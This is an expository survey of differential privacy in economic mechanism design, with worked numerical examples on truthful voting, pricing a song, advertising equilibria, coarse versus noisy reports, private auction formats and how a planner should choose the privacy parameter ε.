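Suppose a resident values every possible outcome at between $0 and $100. Under ε-differential privacy, a lie can multiply her expected value by at most e^ε, so she can gain at most $100 × (e^ε − 1) by lying. That is $10.52 at ε = 0.1 and about $1 at ε = 0.01, so the mechanism is approximately truthful when ε is small.

This limit holds whatever she wants and whatever the others report, and it requires no payments. Exact truthfulness without payments is much harder to achieve. A theorem of Gibbard and Satterthwaite implies that if people's preferences can take any form, every non-trivial rule that makes honesty optimal lets one person dictate the outcome. Pai and Roth point out that approximate truthfulness also limits the gains from collusion. If ten people coordinate their lies at ε = 0.01, none of them can gain more than $10.52. A second-price auction doesn't limit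 these gains, because the two highest bidders can agree that one of them will stay out.

A large population does not produce this effect without noise. In an example from Pai and Roth, a coordinator sends a group to either the beach or the mountains, picking the place that the minority prefers. If mountain lovers have a majority of one, any of them can send everyone to the mountains by claiming to love the beach, which doubles her payoff. With noise in the count, the same lie would only slightly change the odds that the group goes to the mountains.

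Pai and Roth apply the idea to a navigation service that asks drivers for their destinations and suggests routes. A driver's route has to depend on her own destination, so the service uses joint differential privacy, which limits only her effect on other drivers' routes. Suppose the service can compute routes from which no driver would gain more than α by deviating. Then, if the other drivers report honestly and follow their suggested routes, no driver can gain more than 2ε + α by misreporting her destination or ignoring the advice.

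### Why the truth gains little too

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object that if no report changes the outcome much, the truth has almost no advantage over a lie, so people may as well answer carelessly. They add that a lie can be better than the truth for the person telling it, whatever the others do, and that such lies can badly hurt the designer.

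Privacy noise can leave buyers with a small incentive to lie when a seller uses their reports to set a price. Suppose 1,000 buyers each value a song at $1, and the seller uses the exponential mechanism to choose between prices of 50 cents and $1, favouring whichever would raise more revenue according to the reports. Buyers can decide whether to buy once they see the price. A buyer who reports 50 cents instead of $1 makes the higher price slightly less likely and has no other effect, so she can only benefit. At ε = 0.1 she gains less than a cent. But if all the buyers reason this way, nobody reports a value of $1, and revenue falls from about $1,000 to about $500.

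Payments can make honesty exactly optimal, as in Huang and Kannan's version of the exponential mechanism. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz avoid payments by occasionally running a second mechanism whose only purpose is to penalise lies.

In one example, a government can afford two of three retraining programmes. Each person scores the programmes 3, 2 and 1, and afterwards joins whichever of the two funded programmes she prefers. If the government funds the two with the highest total scores, someone who ranks them A, B, C may give B the lowest score to make it less likely to displace A. If the government instead uses the exponential mechanism to choose a pair, with ε = 0.01, this lie reduces her chance of losing A by less than one percentage point, which is worth less than 0.01 points to her.

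Now suppose that 3% of the time the government picks two programmes at random and assigns each person to the one she ranked higher. Our liar ranked C above B. If the government picks B and C, which happens a third of the time, she gets C instead of B and loses a point. Her expected loss is 0.03 × 1/3 = 0.01 points, slightly more than she could gain by lying. Every false ranking reverses the order of at least one pair, so honesty is the best choice for everyone.

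In general, let q be the probability of running the penalty mechanism, p the smallest probability with which it draws an outcome that exposes a given lie, and γ the smallest loss from a lie that it exposes. Honesty is optimal if

q × p × γ ≥ 2ε.

The designer has to balance two losses. A larger q means more decisions ignore what people want, while a smaller ε makes the main mechanism less accurate. The first loss is proportional to ε, and the second is roughly proportional to ln n/(nε) per person. They are about equal when ε is of order √(ln n/n). The total loss per person is then of the same order, so it approaches zero as the population grows.

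The expected penalty for lying has to not depend on population size. Letting a randomly chosen person decide would also punish lies, but in a population of n people each person would have only a 1/n chance of being chosen, so the expected penalty would shrink as the population grew.

The designer also needs the power to hold people to their reports. A government can do this when it assigns people to training programmes based on their reported rankings, but it can't make a voter like a candidate she falsely claimed to prefer. Anyone who sees a person's programme assignment learns something about that person's ranking. Ordinary differential privacy therefore covers only the choice of programmes, while the individual assignments satisfy at most joint differential privacy.

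### A song with a hundred possible prices

Nissim and Xiao apply the penalty method to a digital good, such as a song, that costs nothing to copy. Each buyer values it at a whole number of cents, up to $1, and reports a value. The seller chooses a price between 1 cent and $1, and anyone who reported at least that much has to buy. A buyer who gets the song gains her value minus the price, plus half a cent, so she slightly prefers to have it when the price equals her value.

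The seller draws one of the 100 prices at random with probability q, and otherwise uses the exponential mechanism to choose a price that raises a lot of revenue.

Suppose a buyer values the song at 60 cents. If she reports 61, the lie matters only if the randomly drawn price is 61 cents. She then has to buy and loses half a cent. If she reports 59, the lie matters only if the price is 60 cents, when she misses a gain of half a cent. Each price has a probability of 1/100, so the expected loss from either lie is $0.00005. Larger lies cost more.

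In the main mechanism, the general bound allows a lie to gain up to 2ε dollars. Honesty is therefore optimal if

2ε < q × 0.00005.

With q = 10%, ε has to be below 0.0000025, or 2.5 in a million.

Such a small ε makes the price very noisy. Nissim and Xiao's accuracy bound then guarantees, with 99% probability, that the main mechanism comes within $7.4 million of the best possible revenue. The guarantee is useless if there are fewer than 7.4 million buyers, since they cannot spend more than $7.4 million in total.

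The average loss is smaller than this bound. If values are spread evenly between $0 and $1, the best price is 50 cents and n buyers pay a total of n/4 dollars. In a large market, the main mechanism earns 1/ε dollars less than this on average, or $400,000, which is 1.6% of the revenue from 100 million buyers. With 10 million buyers, the loss is about 15%. With one million, the main mechanism earns about $173,000, compared with $250,000 at the best price and $167,000 at a random one. The penalty draws cost about another 3% with 100 million buyers, but almost nothing with one million, because the main mechanism then does little better than a random price.

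The condition on ε is also stricter than necessary. In this example, over-reporting can only raise the price. Under-reporting shifts a probability of at most about ε/8 from one set of prices to another, so a buyer gains at most about ε/8 dollars from it, not 2ε. An ε of about 0.00004 is therefore small enough, and the average loss falls to about $25,000, which is still a tenth of the revenue with a million buyers.

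Pai and Roth cite an exactly truthful auction for digital goods that is not designed for privacy and loses only on the order of √n in revenue. A seller who cares only about revenue would do better with that auction, but the penalty method also works for many other problems.

### When people dislike exposure

So far, we have assumed that people care only about the outcome. If they also care about what it reveals about them, a tiny advantage for honesty may not be enough to keep them honest. Xiao (2011), in *Is privacy compatible with truthfulness?*, built mechanisms that were both differentially private and exactly truthful, but found that people who value privacy might still prefer to lie. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (Chen, Chong and colleagues, 2011) explains why this is hard to avoid. A mechanism can reward honesty through the outcome only if a person's report influences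 the outcome, and that influence also reveals information about her.

Researchers have modelled the harm from exposure in three ways. Xiao's original model set the harm equal to the value a person places on privacy times the mutual information between her type and the outcome. This measure depends on her strategy, which leads to odd results. *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky, 2011) gives the example of Alice, who offers to make Bob a sandwich and asks whether he wants rye or wholewheat. Bob is equally likely to prefer either and doesn't want Alice to know which he prefers.

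Suppose the right bread is worth $2 to Bob, the wrong one is worth nothing, and each bit of information he reveals costs him $1.50. If he answers truthfully, he reveals one bit and is left with 50 cents. If he tosses a coin, he reveals nothing and gets the right bread half the time, so he expects $1. Under Xiao's measure, Bob does better by tossing the coin. But Alice hears "rye" or "wholewheat" equally often in either case. If she doesn't know that Bob tossed a coin, she will draw the same conclusion from his answer, so he gains no privacy and gets the wrong bread half the time. Xiao later changed the measure.

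Chen and colleagues add that mutual information weights all bits equally, although someone may care far more about hiding the first digit of her salary than the last. It also averages over her possible types, even though she already knows her own type.

Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky assume much less about harm. In their worst-case model, it can range from zero to v × ε, where v measures how much the person values privacy. This range covers harm from abrupt decisions, such as an insurer refusing anyone whose estimated risk passes a certain level. But since the harm may be zero, the designer can't count on exposure to deter lies and has to reward honesty in some other way.

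They illustrate this with a publisher who asks readers to name their favourite magazine and gives each reader a copy of the one she names. The publisher announces which magazine won, and cryptography hides who received what. If a reader values her favourite at least $1 more than any other magazine, honesty is her best choice when vε is less than $1, so at v = $20, ε has to be below 0.05. With five magazines and ε = 0.05, the exponential mechanism has a 99% chance of picking one within 240 votes of the most popular.

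Some readers may value privacy much more than others, and no fixed reward can satisfy all of them. The publisher can set a limit on v and ignore the votes of readers who report a value above it. These readers may answer dishonestly, and each can distort the gap between two magazines by up to two votes, so 100 of them raise the margin of error from 240 votes to 440. The protection from ε still applies to them, and it also covers the fact that they value privacy highly. In a larger population, the publisher can choose a smaller ε, so fewer readers exceed the limit.

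The same concern tightens the condition in the song example, where (2 + v)ε must now be below q × 0.00005. If the price for privacy, v, is $2, the largest permitted ε is halved.

Chen and colleagues model the harm from each outcome separately. They assume that an outcome does a person little harm if it would have been almost equally likely whatever she reported, because an observer who knows the others' reports can then learn little about her from it. The harm may also be negative, since some people like others to know flattering things about them.

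### A private election

Chen and colleagues apply their model to a vote between two candidates, A and B. The town counts the true votes, adds Laplace noise to A's lead, and announces only the winner. The noise needs a scale of 2/ε, as in Nissim and Xiao's similar election, but Chen and colleagues use 1/ε.

Consider a voter who prefers A, and hold the noise and everyone else's votes fixed. If her vote doesn't change the winner, then lying doesn't change the outcome or what it reveals. The harm depends on the winner, the mechanism and the others' votes, and all of these stay the same. If her vote does change the winner, an honest vote elects A and a lie elects B. Let w be what A's victory is worth to her, and suppose that exposure costs her between zero and vε under either result. Lying can then save her at most vε and costs her w, so honesty is best when

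vε < w.

If she might welcome what one result reveals and dislike what the other reveals, the difference can be as large as 2vε, and the condition becomes 2vε < w. If w = $100 and v = $20, it holds for any ε below 2.5. The condition doesn't depend on the number of voters. By the same argument, she should vote instead of staying home, since abstaining can only help B.

The election is also accurate. With noise of scale 2/ε, an average of at most 0.37/ε voters lose their preferred result because of the noise, however many people vote. At ε = 1, this is less than one voter.

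The worst-case model gives a very different answer in a landslide. Suppose two thirds of 10,000 voters prefer A, so the lead is about 3,300. At ε = 1, the chance that one vote matters is practically zero, and so is the reward for honesty. Under the worst-case model, an honest vote could still cost the voter $20 in exposure and a dishonest one nothing, even though A wins either way. To guarantee that honesty is the better choice, the town would have to reduce ε to about 0.00055, so that one vote matters often enough. The noise would then have a scale of about 3,600 votes, and B would win 20% of the time.

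Chen and colleagues avoid this by noting that a vote affects exposure only when it changes the winner. Reducing ε lowers a voter's influence on the result, but the expected change in harm falls faster, because a smaller ε reduces both the chance that her vote changes the winner and the harm if it does.

The argument requires the town to keep the vote count secret. If it published the noisy lead, switching one vote would shift that number by 2 even in a landslide. A voter could then lie to reduce her exposure without changing the winner. Xiao similarly found that publishing a noisy count of every type may reveal too much for honesty to be optimal.

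A similar method can choose a bus stop along a road. The town adds a random number of imaginary residents at each possible stop, then picks the median of the locations preferred by real and imaginary residents. A lie either leaves the median unchanged or moves it further from the liar's preferred location. Honesty is therefore best if neighbouring stops are far enough apart that the extra walk outweighs any privacy gained by lying.

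Neither method works for people who don't care which outcome wins, because they lose nothing by lying. Chen and colleagues use payments to give them a reason to be honest, and add noise to each option's total value to limit what the payments reveal. This guarantee requires a lot of noise. Suppose there are two options, values are whole dollars up to $100, and v is $20. The proof then requires ε to be below about 0.00006, so the noise on each total has a scale of about $3.2 million, far more than the $500,000 that the library in a town of 10,000 was worth.

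Chen and colleagues acknowledge several limits of measuring harm by small changes in an observer's beliefs. Someone can lose a job if a small change moves her one place down a ranking, though she usually can't know the cut-off in advance. The model also ignores what other people's votes reveal about a person. If everybody in a precinct supports the same candidate, announcing the winner reveals whom they all support. And some people may care about how their report affects their view of themselves, which noise in the outcome can't change.

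### When people adapt to the noise

In the models discussed so far, people respond to noise only by changing what they report to the mechanism. In a market, noise can also change what people buy, and sellers who anticipate this may change their prices. *The Strange Case of Privacy in Equilibrium Models* (Cummings, Ligett and colleagues, 2015) shows that adding noise can then increase the amount of information revealed.

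The model has a shopper, a seller and an advertiser. The shopper decides whether to buy a good at the seller's price. The advertiser then receives a signal of whether she bought it, reversed with probability δ, and shows her an advertisement for a credit card with either a low or a high interest rate. The advertiser wants to offer the low rate only to creditworthy people, but every shopper wants it. The shopper doesn't care about privacy for its own sake.

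In the main example, the shopper's value for the good is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the higher her value, the more likely she is to be creditworthy. A shopper who values the good at $70 is creditworthy with probability 70%. The better advertisement is worth $100 to her. Suppose the advertiser shows it whenever the signal indicates that she bought the good.

At a noise level of δ = 1/4, buying raises a consumer's chance of seeing the better advertisement from 25% to 75%. That increase is worth $50 to her, so she will pay up to $50 more than she values the good. The seller therefore charges $75, and everyone who values the good at $25 or more buys it. Without noise, a purchase guarantees the better advertisement, so the seller charges $100 and everybody buys. The signal is then perfectly accurate but reveals nothing about anyone's type, because all types buy.

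| δ | Price | Share who buy | Belief that she is creditworthy after a "bought" signal | After a "did not buy" signal | Information about her type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 100% | 50% | never occurs | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | $90 | 90% | 54% | 30% | 0.026 bits |
| 0.25 | $75 | 75% | 57.5% | 37.5% | 0.027 bits |
| 0.5 | $50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

The advertiser learns the most about shoppers, about 0.031 bits, when δ is near 0.18. Below that level, adding noise increases what the advertiser learns, because fewer people buy just to look creditworthy and a purchase becomes better evidence. If shoppers ignored the advertisements, noise would reduce what the advertiser learns, and a "bought" signal would raise the advertiser's belief to 75% without noise but only to 62.5% at δ = 1/4.

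Some noise can also help the advertiser. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the advertiser picks the right advertisement 59% of the time at δ = 1/4, compared with 50% when there is no noise or when the signal is all noise. The seller earns the most without noise, averaging $100 per shopper compared with $56.25 at δ = 1/4.

The formulas in Cummings and colleagues' paper imply that noise helps shoppers in this example, although the paper says that shoppers, too, do best without it. As long as the advertiser responds to the signal, a shopper's average gain is $50 × (1 + δ²), which rises from $50 without noise to $62.50 at δ = 1/2. With less noise, more people buy at a loss to look creditworthy, so the seller charges more.

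Noise can still hurt shoppers by changing the advertiser's strategy. Suppose the advertiser offers the low rate only to shoppers it thinks are more than 55% likely to be creditworthy. When δ is above 0.4, no signal raises the probability that high, so every shopper sees the high rate and gains only $12.50 on average. At δ = 0.38, a "bought" signal is just enough, and the average gain jumps to about $57. If the advertiser's threshold is 45% instead, high noise helps shoppers. Above δ = 0.4, they all see the low rate and gain $112.50 on average. With slightly less noise, the advertiser starts to distinguish between them, and their average gain falls to $58.

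These jumps depend on everyone knowing δ and responding to it correctly, which is a demanding assumption for shoppers. The seller's promise about privacy also has to be credible. *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (2024) finds that a seller can gain from being able to make such a promise binding, for instance through privacy law, and from audits that reveal its past behavior.

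## Would asking coarser questions work better than adding noise?

A seller can also protect buyers' privacy by asking for less detail. A buyer could truthfully report which of a few ranges her value falls in, instead of reporting an exact value with noise added. *Bayesian privacy* (Eilat, Eliaz and Mu, 2021) studies a seller who may learn only a limited amount about each buyer. The seller can accept noisy messages, but earns the most by sorting buyers into ranges without noise. This result depends on how the paper measures privacy and on who would have to add the noise.

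### A limit on what the seller learns

Suppose an internet provider sells connections of different quality. A buyer's type is the most she will pay per unit of quality. The provider knows how types are distributed but not each buyer's type. If nothing limits what it may learn, it offers a continuous range of qualities at different prices, and each buyer's choice reveals her exact type.

Eilat and colleagues measure how much the provider learns with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its beliefs before and after the buyer's message. This is the average of ln(new probability/old probability) over the buyer's possible types, weighted by the new probabilities. The divergence may not exceed a limit κ after any message, so at κ = 0 the provider learns nothing.

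If a buyer truthfully says that she belongs to a group containing a share s of all buyers, every type in the group becomes 1/s times as likely and every other type becomes impossible. The divergence is therefore ln(1/s), which is within the limit κ exactly when s is at least e^(−κ). At κ = ln 2, for example, each group must contain at least half the buyers. A regulator can check this by counting how many customers bought each product. Eilat and colleagues compare the rule to the US government's practice of publishing statistics only for cells with a minimum number of people or firms.

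Noisy messages don't help the provider because buyers have to send them willingly. If two messages lead to the same product at the same price, the provider can merge them, which reveals less about buyers without changing what anyone buys or pays. Buyers with higher types choose higher quality, so the types that choose each product form an interval. Only a buyer exactly on the boundary between two intervals is indifferent between products, so she is the only one willing to choose at random.

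### Two groups or three

Suppose types are spread evenly between $10 and $20, and a connection of quality q costs the provider q²/2 dollars. If κ is below ln 2, or about 0.69, each group must contain more than half the buyers, so there can be only one group and one product. The provider earns the most by selling quality 10 for $100, which even the $10 buyers will pay. Supplying that quality costs $50, so the profit is $50 per buyer.

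At κ = ln 2, the provider can split buyers into two equal groups at $15. An extra unit of quality for the lower group raises that group's price by $10, but it also makes the cheaper product more attractive to the upper group, so the provider has to cut the upper price by $5. The net gain is $5 per lower-group buyer. At quality q, an extra unit costs q dollars, so the provider stops at quality 5 for the lower group. An extra unit for the upper group brings in $15, so the provider stops at quality 15 for that group. The prices are $50 and $200, and a $15 buyer is indifferent between the two products.

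| Groups | Smallest κ that allows it | Qualities | Prices | Profit per buyer | Average gain of buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | $100 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 5 and 15 | $50 and $200 | $62.50 | $37.50 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 3.3, 10 and 16.7 | $33, $122 and $233 | $64.81 | $35.19 |
| No limit | no finite value | 0 to 20 | $0 to $300 | $66.67 | $33.33 |

The first split, from one group to two, recovers three quarters of the profit that the provider loses under full privacy. In this example, the remaining loss is one sixtieth of the sum of the cubes of the groups' widths, so equal widths are best. Nothing changes between κ = 0.69 and κ = 1.10, because the provider can't form a third group until the limit allows groups of one third.

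A limit on the average divergence is more permissive than the same limit on every message. With an average limit of 0.325, the provider can put the top 10% of buyers in one group and everyone else in another, and earn $54.50, even though the divergence for those top buyers is ln 10, or about 2.3. If the 0.325 limit applied to every message, the provider could offer only one product.

### Who gains from privacy

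Buyers in the example gain the most under full privacy and the least when the provider learns everything. Eilat and colleagues prove that this holds for a wide class of distributions if marginal cost rises at a constant or increasing rate. With a single product, the provider has no reason to degrade a cheap option to charge more for a better one.

Total welfare, meaning profit plus buyers' gains, is $100 in every row of the table. This equality across rows depends on types being evenly spread. With the same quadratic costs, full privacy gives the lowest total welfare if higher types are rarer than lower ones, and the highest if they are more common. For example, if the density of types falls in a straight line, so types near $10 are three times as common as types near $20, moving from full privacy to none raises total welfare from $91.67 to $93.93 per buyer. The provider gains $10.23 and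 buyers lose $7.97.

The result for buyers also assumes that the provider wants to serve even the lowest types. If types run from $0 to $20 instead, full privacy is the worst case for buyers. A provider that has to treat everyone identically can't charge anything, because some buyers would pay nothing, so it sells nothing and buyers gain nothing. At κ = ln 2 it can serve only the upper half, and the average gain across all buyers is $25. With no privacy the average gain is about $17.

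### If a device adds the noise

The case against noise is weaker if buyers don't have to add it themselves. Suppose again that types lie between $10 and $20. Each buyer tells a trusted device whether her type is in the upper or lower half, and the device flips her answer with probability 1/4. The provider supplies quality 12.5 after an "upper" report and 7.5 after a "lower" one. With suitable prices, buyers report truthfully and expect to gain by taking part, and the provider earns $53.13 per buyer.

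The divergence is only 0.13, so a limit at that level would allow the flipped report but no grouping. Without the device, the provider would earn $50. Coarse questions are therefore best in Eilat and colleagues' model partly because buyers control their own messages. The device has a drawback, since a buyer must accept the product and bill that follow from the flipped report, as residents do in the library scheme.

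### What each measure protects

A truthful report of a range fails differential privacy at every finite ε. A buyer whose type is $15.01 always reports "upper" and one whose type is $14.99 never does, so the probability ratio is infinite. Conversely, a report that satisfies local privacy at ε never produces a divergence above ε.

The two measures also protect different secrets. From a truthful "upper" report, the provider learns for certain that the buyer's type is at least $15 but learns nothing about whether it is $16 or $19. If each report is flipped with probability 1/4, an "upper" report makes the provider only 75% sure that her type is at least $15. The true range is exactly what a lender needs if it later rejects everyone below $15, but it is much less useful to a later seller who wants to charge each buyer her exact value.

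Eilat and colleagues prefer to measure privacy relative to what the seller already believes, since disclosing something public reveals nothing new. Unlike ε, their measure therefore depends on the distribution of types. It ignores how far apart types are. They defend this by noting that nobody can predict how the data will be used, and that learning someone is one of two similar types can reveal either more or less than learning she is one of two very different types. Narrowing someone's address to two adjacent streets in Provo, Utah, reveals more than narrowing it to one street in Los Angeles or another in New York. But learning that someone is either extremely obese or extremely underweight reveals more than learning that she weighs 150 or 160 pounds.

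Coarse reports protect buyers much less when several sellers ask. Suppose one seller splits buyers at $15 and another at $15.50. A buyer who truthfully answers "above $15" and "below $15.50" reveals a divergence of 0.69 to the first and 0.60 to the second. Anyone who sees both answers knows her type to within 50 cents. Only 5% of buyers fall in that range, so the combined divergence is 3.0, more than twice the sum of the two. Under differential privacy, the combined privacy loss from two noisy answers is at most the sum of their ε's.

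### When there are only two types

In the library vote, each resident has either a high or a low value, so the only coarser option is to ask nothing. Pourbabaee and Echenique call a partition too blunt for this setting and consider flips more natural. If the two types are equally common, a truthful report has a divergence of 0.69. A town that limits divergence to less than that can't use truthful reports, but it can use flips to bring the divergence down to any level. With b = 0 and 10,001 residents, majority rule with reports flipped with probability 1/4 has an expected surplus of about 10 units, which is half the surplus with truthful reports, compared with zero if the town collects no reports.

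The town could also ask fewer people. A majority vote among 2,501 randomly chosen residents, with no noise, yields the same 10 units as flipping everybody's report. Three quarters of the town discloses nothing, but the remaining quarter is fully exposed. An average measure of privacy would again hide this difference.

### Both measures as limits on beliefs

Xu and Zhao (2025), in *Privacy-Constrained Signals*, describe both kinds of privacy as restrictions on what an observer may come to believe. A message satisfies a privacy rule if it always leaves the observer with a belief in the set the rule permits. Under Bayesian privacy, that set contains every belief whose divergence from the starting belief is at most κ. Under inferential privacy, it contains every belief that changes the odds between any two groups of types by a factor of at most e^ε. For a single person's message about her own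 type, inferential privacy is the same as local differential privacy.

They then show that the reports that reveal as much as a rule allows are those that always lead to an extreme point of the permitted set, meaning a belief that is not a mixture of other permitted beliefs. For inferential privacy, each extreme point splits the types into two groups and raises the odds of every type in one group relative to every type in the other by a factor of exactly e^ε. Within each group, the relative probabilities stay the same.

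The flipped "upper or lower half" report has this form and is both coarse and noisy. The k-answer randomised response has the same form, except that one of the two groups contains a single type. So a designer who wants differential privacy may still benefit from coarse questions if the answers are also noisy.

The same framework explains why the device could help the internet provider. At κ = 0.13, a single group uses none of the permitted divergence, so more informative messages are allowed. But Xu and Zhao describe only which messages are permitted, and the provider also has to get buyers to send them. The framework can also treat only part of a person's data as sensitive, such as her race and gender but not her purchase history. The designer can then first release a permitted amount about the sensitive part, and then anything else that reveals no more about it.

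### Choosing an auction format

An auctioneer can also limit what bidders disclose by changing the order and wording of its questions, without changing who wins or what they pay. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* gives a commercial reason for bidders to care about this. In a 2022 complaint, Texas and other plaintiffs alleged that Google had used advertisers' past bids to set personal minimum prices for them in later auctions. If so, an advertiser who lost an auction would have given Google more information than it needed to run that auction.

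If three bidders have values of $90, $70 and $40, a sealed-bid second-price auction shows the auctioneer all three values, while an ascending auction hides the winner's. According to Gao and Tang, bidders learn the same amount in both formats, because the winner sees the second-highest value in her bill.

Haupt and Hitzig propose an ascending-join auction that reveals less to the auctioneer. The auction starts with two bidders and adds the others one at a time. If the $90 and $70 bidders go first, the price stops at $70. The auctioneer then asks the third bidder whether she would pay at least $70. She says no, so her exact value of $40 stays hidden. But she learns from the question that the second-highest value among the earlier bidders is $70, which she wouldn't learn in an ordinary ascending auction.

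Gao and Tang say an auction format is on the privacy frontier if no other format with the same winners and payments reveals less to one person without revealing more to another. The ascending auction is on the frontier, but the sealed-bid second-price auction is not. They also design a first-price auction that protects the privacy of one chosen bidder. The others submit sealed bids, and the auctioneer then offers her the item at a falling price until she accepts or the price reaches the highest sealed bid. The auctioneer never learns her exact value if she loses, and the other bidders don't learn what she paid if she wins.

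The comparison assumes that the auctioneer talks to each bidder separately, uses no randomness or cryptography, and can't forget an answer. It also assumes that worries about privacy don't change how people bid.

Bidders can keep more private if the auctioneer can count answers without seeing who gave them. In the example, she raises the price and asks at each step whether at least two bidders would pay more. The answer is first "no" at $70. She then asks who would pay more than $70, and sells to the one bidder who says yes. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* shows that a second-price auction using such questions can reveal no more than its outcome requires. The auctioneer never learns that one bidder's value was $40, or which of the two losers set the price. But bidders have to trust whatever system does the counting.

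None of these formats reduces surplus, because the item goes to the same person as before. For the same reason, they can't hide what the outcome itself reveals. In a first-price auction, anyone who sees the price and knows the bidding strategy can work out the winner's value.

### Random bills

In *Privacy Preserving Auctions*, Eilat and colleagues use the random payments mentioned earlier to hide the winner's value from people who see the published price. The highest bidder still wins, but she pays either zero or a large amount K. The probability of paying K is the second-highest bid divided by K, so she pays the second-highest bid on average and truthful bidding remains optimal.

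Suppose the winner values the item at $90 and the runner-up at $70. At K = $100, the winner pays $100 with probability 70% and otherwise pays nothing. Her average gain is $20, the same as in a second-price auction. For two bidders whose values are evenly spread between $0 and $100, the published price of a second-price auction reveals 0.44 bits about the winner's value on average. The lottery reveals 0.05 bits at K = $100 and 0.004 bits at K = $1,000, and the amount approaches zero as K grows. Eilat and colleagues prove that no auction reveals less if it is efficient, has the same cap on payments, and always makes truthful bidding optimal.

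The scheme depends on bidders who care only about their average payment and can afford to pay K. At K = $1,000, the winner in the example has a 7% chance of paying $1,000 for something worth $90 to her. Eilat and colleagues regard such extreme payments as an illustration rather than a recommendation.

The advantage disappears if the winner may never pay more than the item is worth to her. The auctioneer could still randomly charge her either nothing or her own bid, with a 7/9 probability of charging $90, but the charge would reveal her exact value whenever she had to pay. Eilat and colleagues show that, for a broad class of distributions, the ordinary second-price auction is the most private of the efficient options under this restriction.

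### Other people's types as noise

A rule without randomness can't satisfy differential privacy, which protects a person even from an observer who knows everybody else's report. Leung and Lui (2012), in *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness*, consider an observer who knows less. If the other residents' types are independent random draws, the observer's uncertainty about their reports can hide any one resident's report. The town can then use an exactly efficient rule. Leung and Lui consider this important for decisions such as presidential elections and kidney allocation, where deliberately choosing a worse outcome may be unethical.

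Their definition uses the same inequality as approximate differential privacy, including the slack η, but the probabilities come from other people's types instead of added noise. The inequality must hold even if up to k other people report whatever they like or have their reports known to the observer.

Suppose a trusted party publishes the exact number of favourable reports in a town of 10,000 where each resident's type is a fair coin toss. The count of the other residents' favourable reports has a standard deviation of 50, so a shift of one vote is very hard to detect. At ε = 0.1, the necessary slack is about one in a billion. The town builds the library exactly when it should and loses no surplus to privacy.

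Leung and Lui prove a guarantee of this kind for any rule that bases the decision on how many people reported each type, as long as every type is reasonably common. Under the odd-or-even rule, privacy is even perfect against an observer who sees only the decision, because the library is equally likely to be built whatever a given resident reports. But flipped reports also disrupt this rule the most.

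As in central differential privacy, people gain little by lying, because a lie barely changes the probability of any outcome. In an election with several candidates, each expected to get at least a fixed share of the votes, the possible gain from lying approaches zero as the number of voters grows. This holds even if a fixed share of voters lie and small groups coordinate.

The proof gives a weaker guarantee when the town chooses between two options by adding up dollar values, because the slack then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Publishing one randomly chosen resident's report under her name needs a slack of only 1/n, so this guarantee alone doesn't rule out exposing someone.

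All of this protection comes from what the observer doesn't know. If he knows 9,900 of the other reports in the library example, only 99 remain uncertain, and at ε = 0.1 the slack rises from one in a billion to about 4%. If he knows all of them, he can subtract them from the published count and learn the last resident's answer. The guarantee also weakens if neighbours' types are closely linked, because there is then less independent variation to mask any one report.

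Publishing exact counts repeatedly can expose someone even to an observer who knows nobody's type. Suppose the town publishes a count of 5,012, a new resident moves in and answers the questionnaire, and the town then publishes 5,013. If nobody else has changed their answer, the difference is her report. Adding fresh Laplace noise to each count would have left the observer unsure what she reported.

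## How should the noise level be set?

Every result so far took the noise level as given. Choosing it means weighing lost accuracy against lost privacy, so somebody has to decide what privacy is worth. An authority can decide on everyone's behalf, or a buyer can pay people for the privacy they give up.

### A planner's rule

Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, take the side of the authority. They treat privacy and accuracy as public goods, because a statistical agency gives everyone the same ε and publishes the same figures for everyone. Let v be what a person loses per unit of ε, and w what she gains per unit of accuracy. A planner who maximizes the sum of everyone's utility should choose the ε at which

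accuracy gained per extra unit of ε = (average v) / (average w).

The left side is the extra accuracy that the technology can provide for one more unit of privacy loss, and the right side is the extra accuracy that people would want in return for that loss. If the left side is larger, the planner should raise ε.

The rule is easy to apply to the library vote. With b = 0 and 10,001 residents, surplus falls in a straight line as the flip probability δ rises, and equals $2,000 × (1 − 2δ). A small increase in ε raises 1 − 2δ by 2δ(1 − δ) times that increase, so the best δ satisfies

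$2,000 × 2δ(1 − δ) = 10,000 × v.

If residents lose an average of 5 cents per unit of ε, the best δ is about 0.15, which means an ε of 1.8. If they lose 10 cents or more, the town should not ask them anything. If a trusted party adds noise only to the count, the best ε at 5 cents is about 0.15, because the count is already accurate at that level. The best ε therefore depends on where the noise is added as well as on residents' preferences.

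Abowd and Schmutte's own example is Title I, a US programme that funds school districts according to how many poor children they have. They imagine that the Census Bureau adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the count for each of 13,000 districts. The planner's loss from inaccuracy is the sum of the squared errors in funding, in dollars. The square of the funding rate per child averages about 20 million, and v is $1,400 for each of 46 million school-age children. The condition becomes

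4 × 13,000 × 20,000,000 / ε³ = 46,000,000 × 1,400,

which gives an ε of about 2.5.

| Choice of ε | ε | Typical funding error per district | Error per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on privacy and accuracy | 2.52 | $2,509 | $0.70 |
| Privacy weighted at 0.15 of accuracy | 4.74 | $1,334 | $0.38 |
| Set at a level privacy advocates favour | 0.1 | about $63,000 | about $18 |

The second row reflects the idea that misallocated funds affect the whole population, while only the children lose privacy.

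### What is a child's privacy worth?

The $1,400 is the weakest number in this calculation. It comes from a Justice Department estimate of what identity theft costs victims who lose at least a dollar. But v should be an expected loss, which includes the chance of becoming a victim. If that chance were 1%, v would be $14 and the best ε about 11.7. The connection to identity theft is also loose, since a family may mind others knowing that it is poor even if nobody steals anything.

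Because ε depends on the cube root of v, dividing v by 100 multiplies ε by only 4.6. But the privacy guarantee weakens far more, since one child's data could now change the probability of a published result by a factor of about 120,000 instead of 12.

The model also assumes that the harm from exposure is proportional to ε. Abowd and Schmutte derive this from a worst-case harm proportional to e^ε − 1, which is close to ε only when ε is small. At ε = 2.52, e^ε − 1 is 11.4. Using e^ε − 1 instead of ε in the model lowers the best ε to about 1.5.

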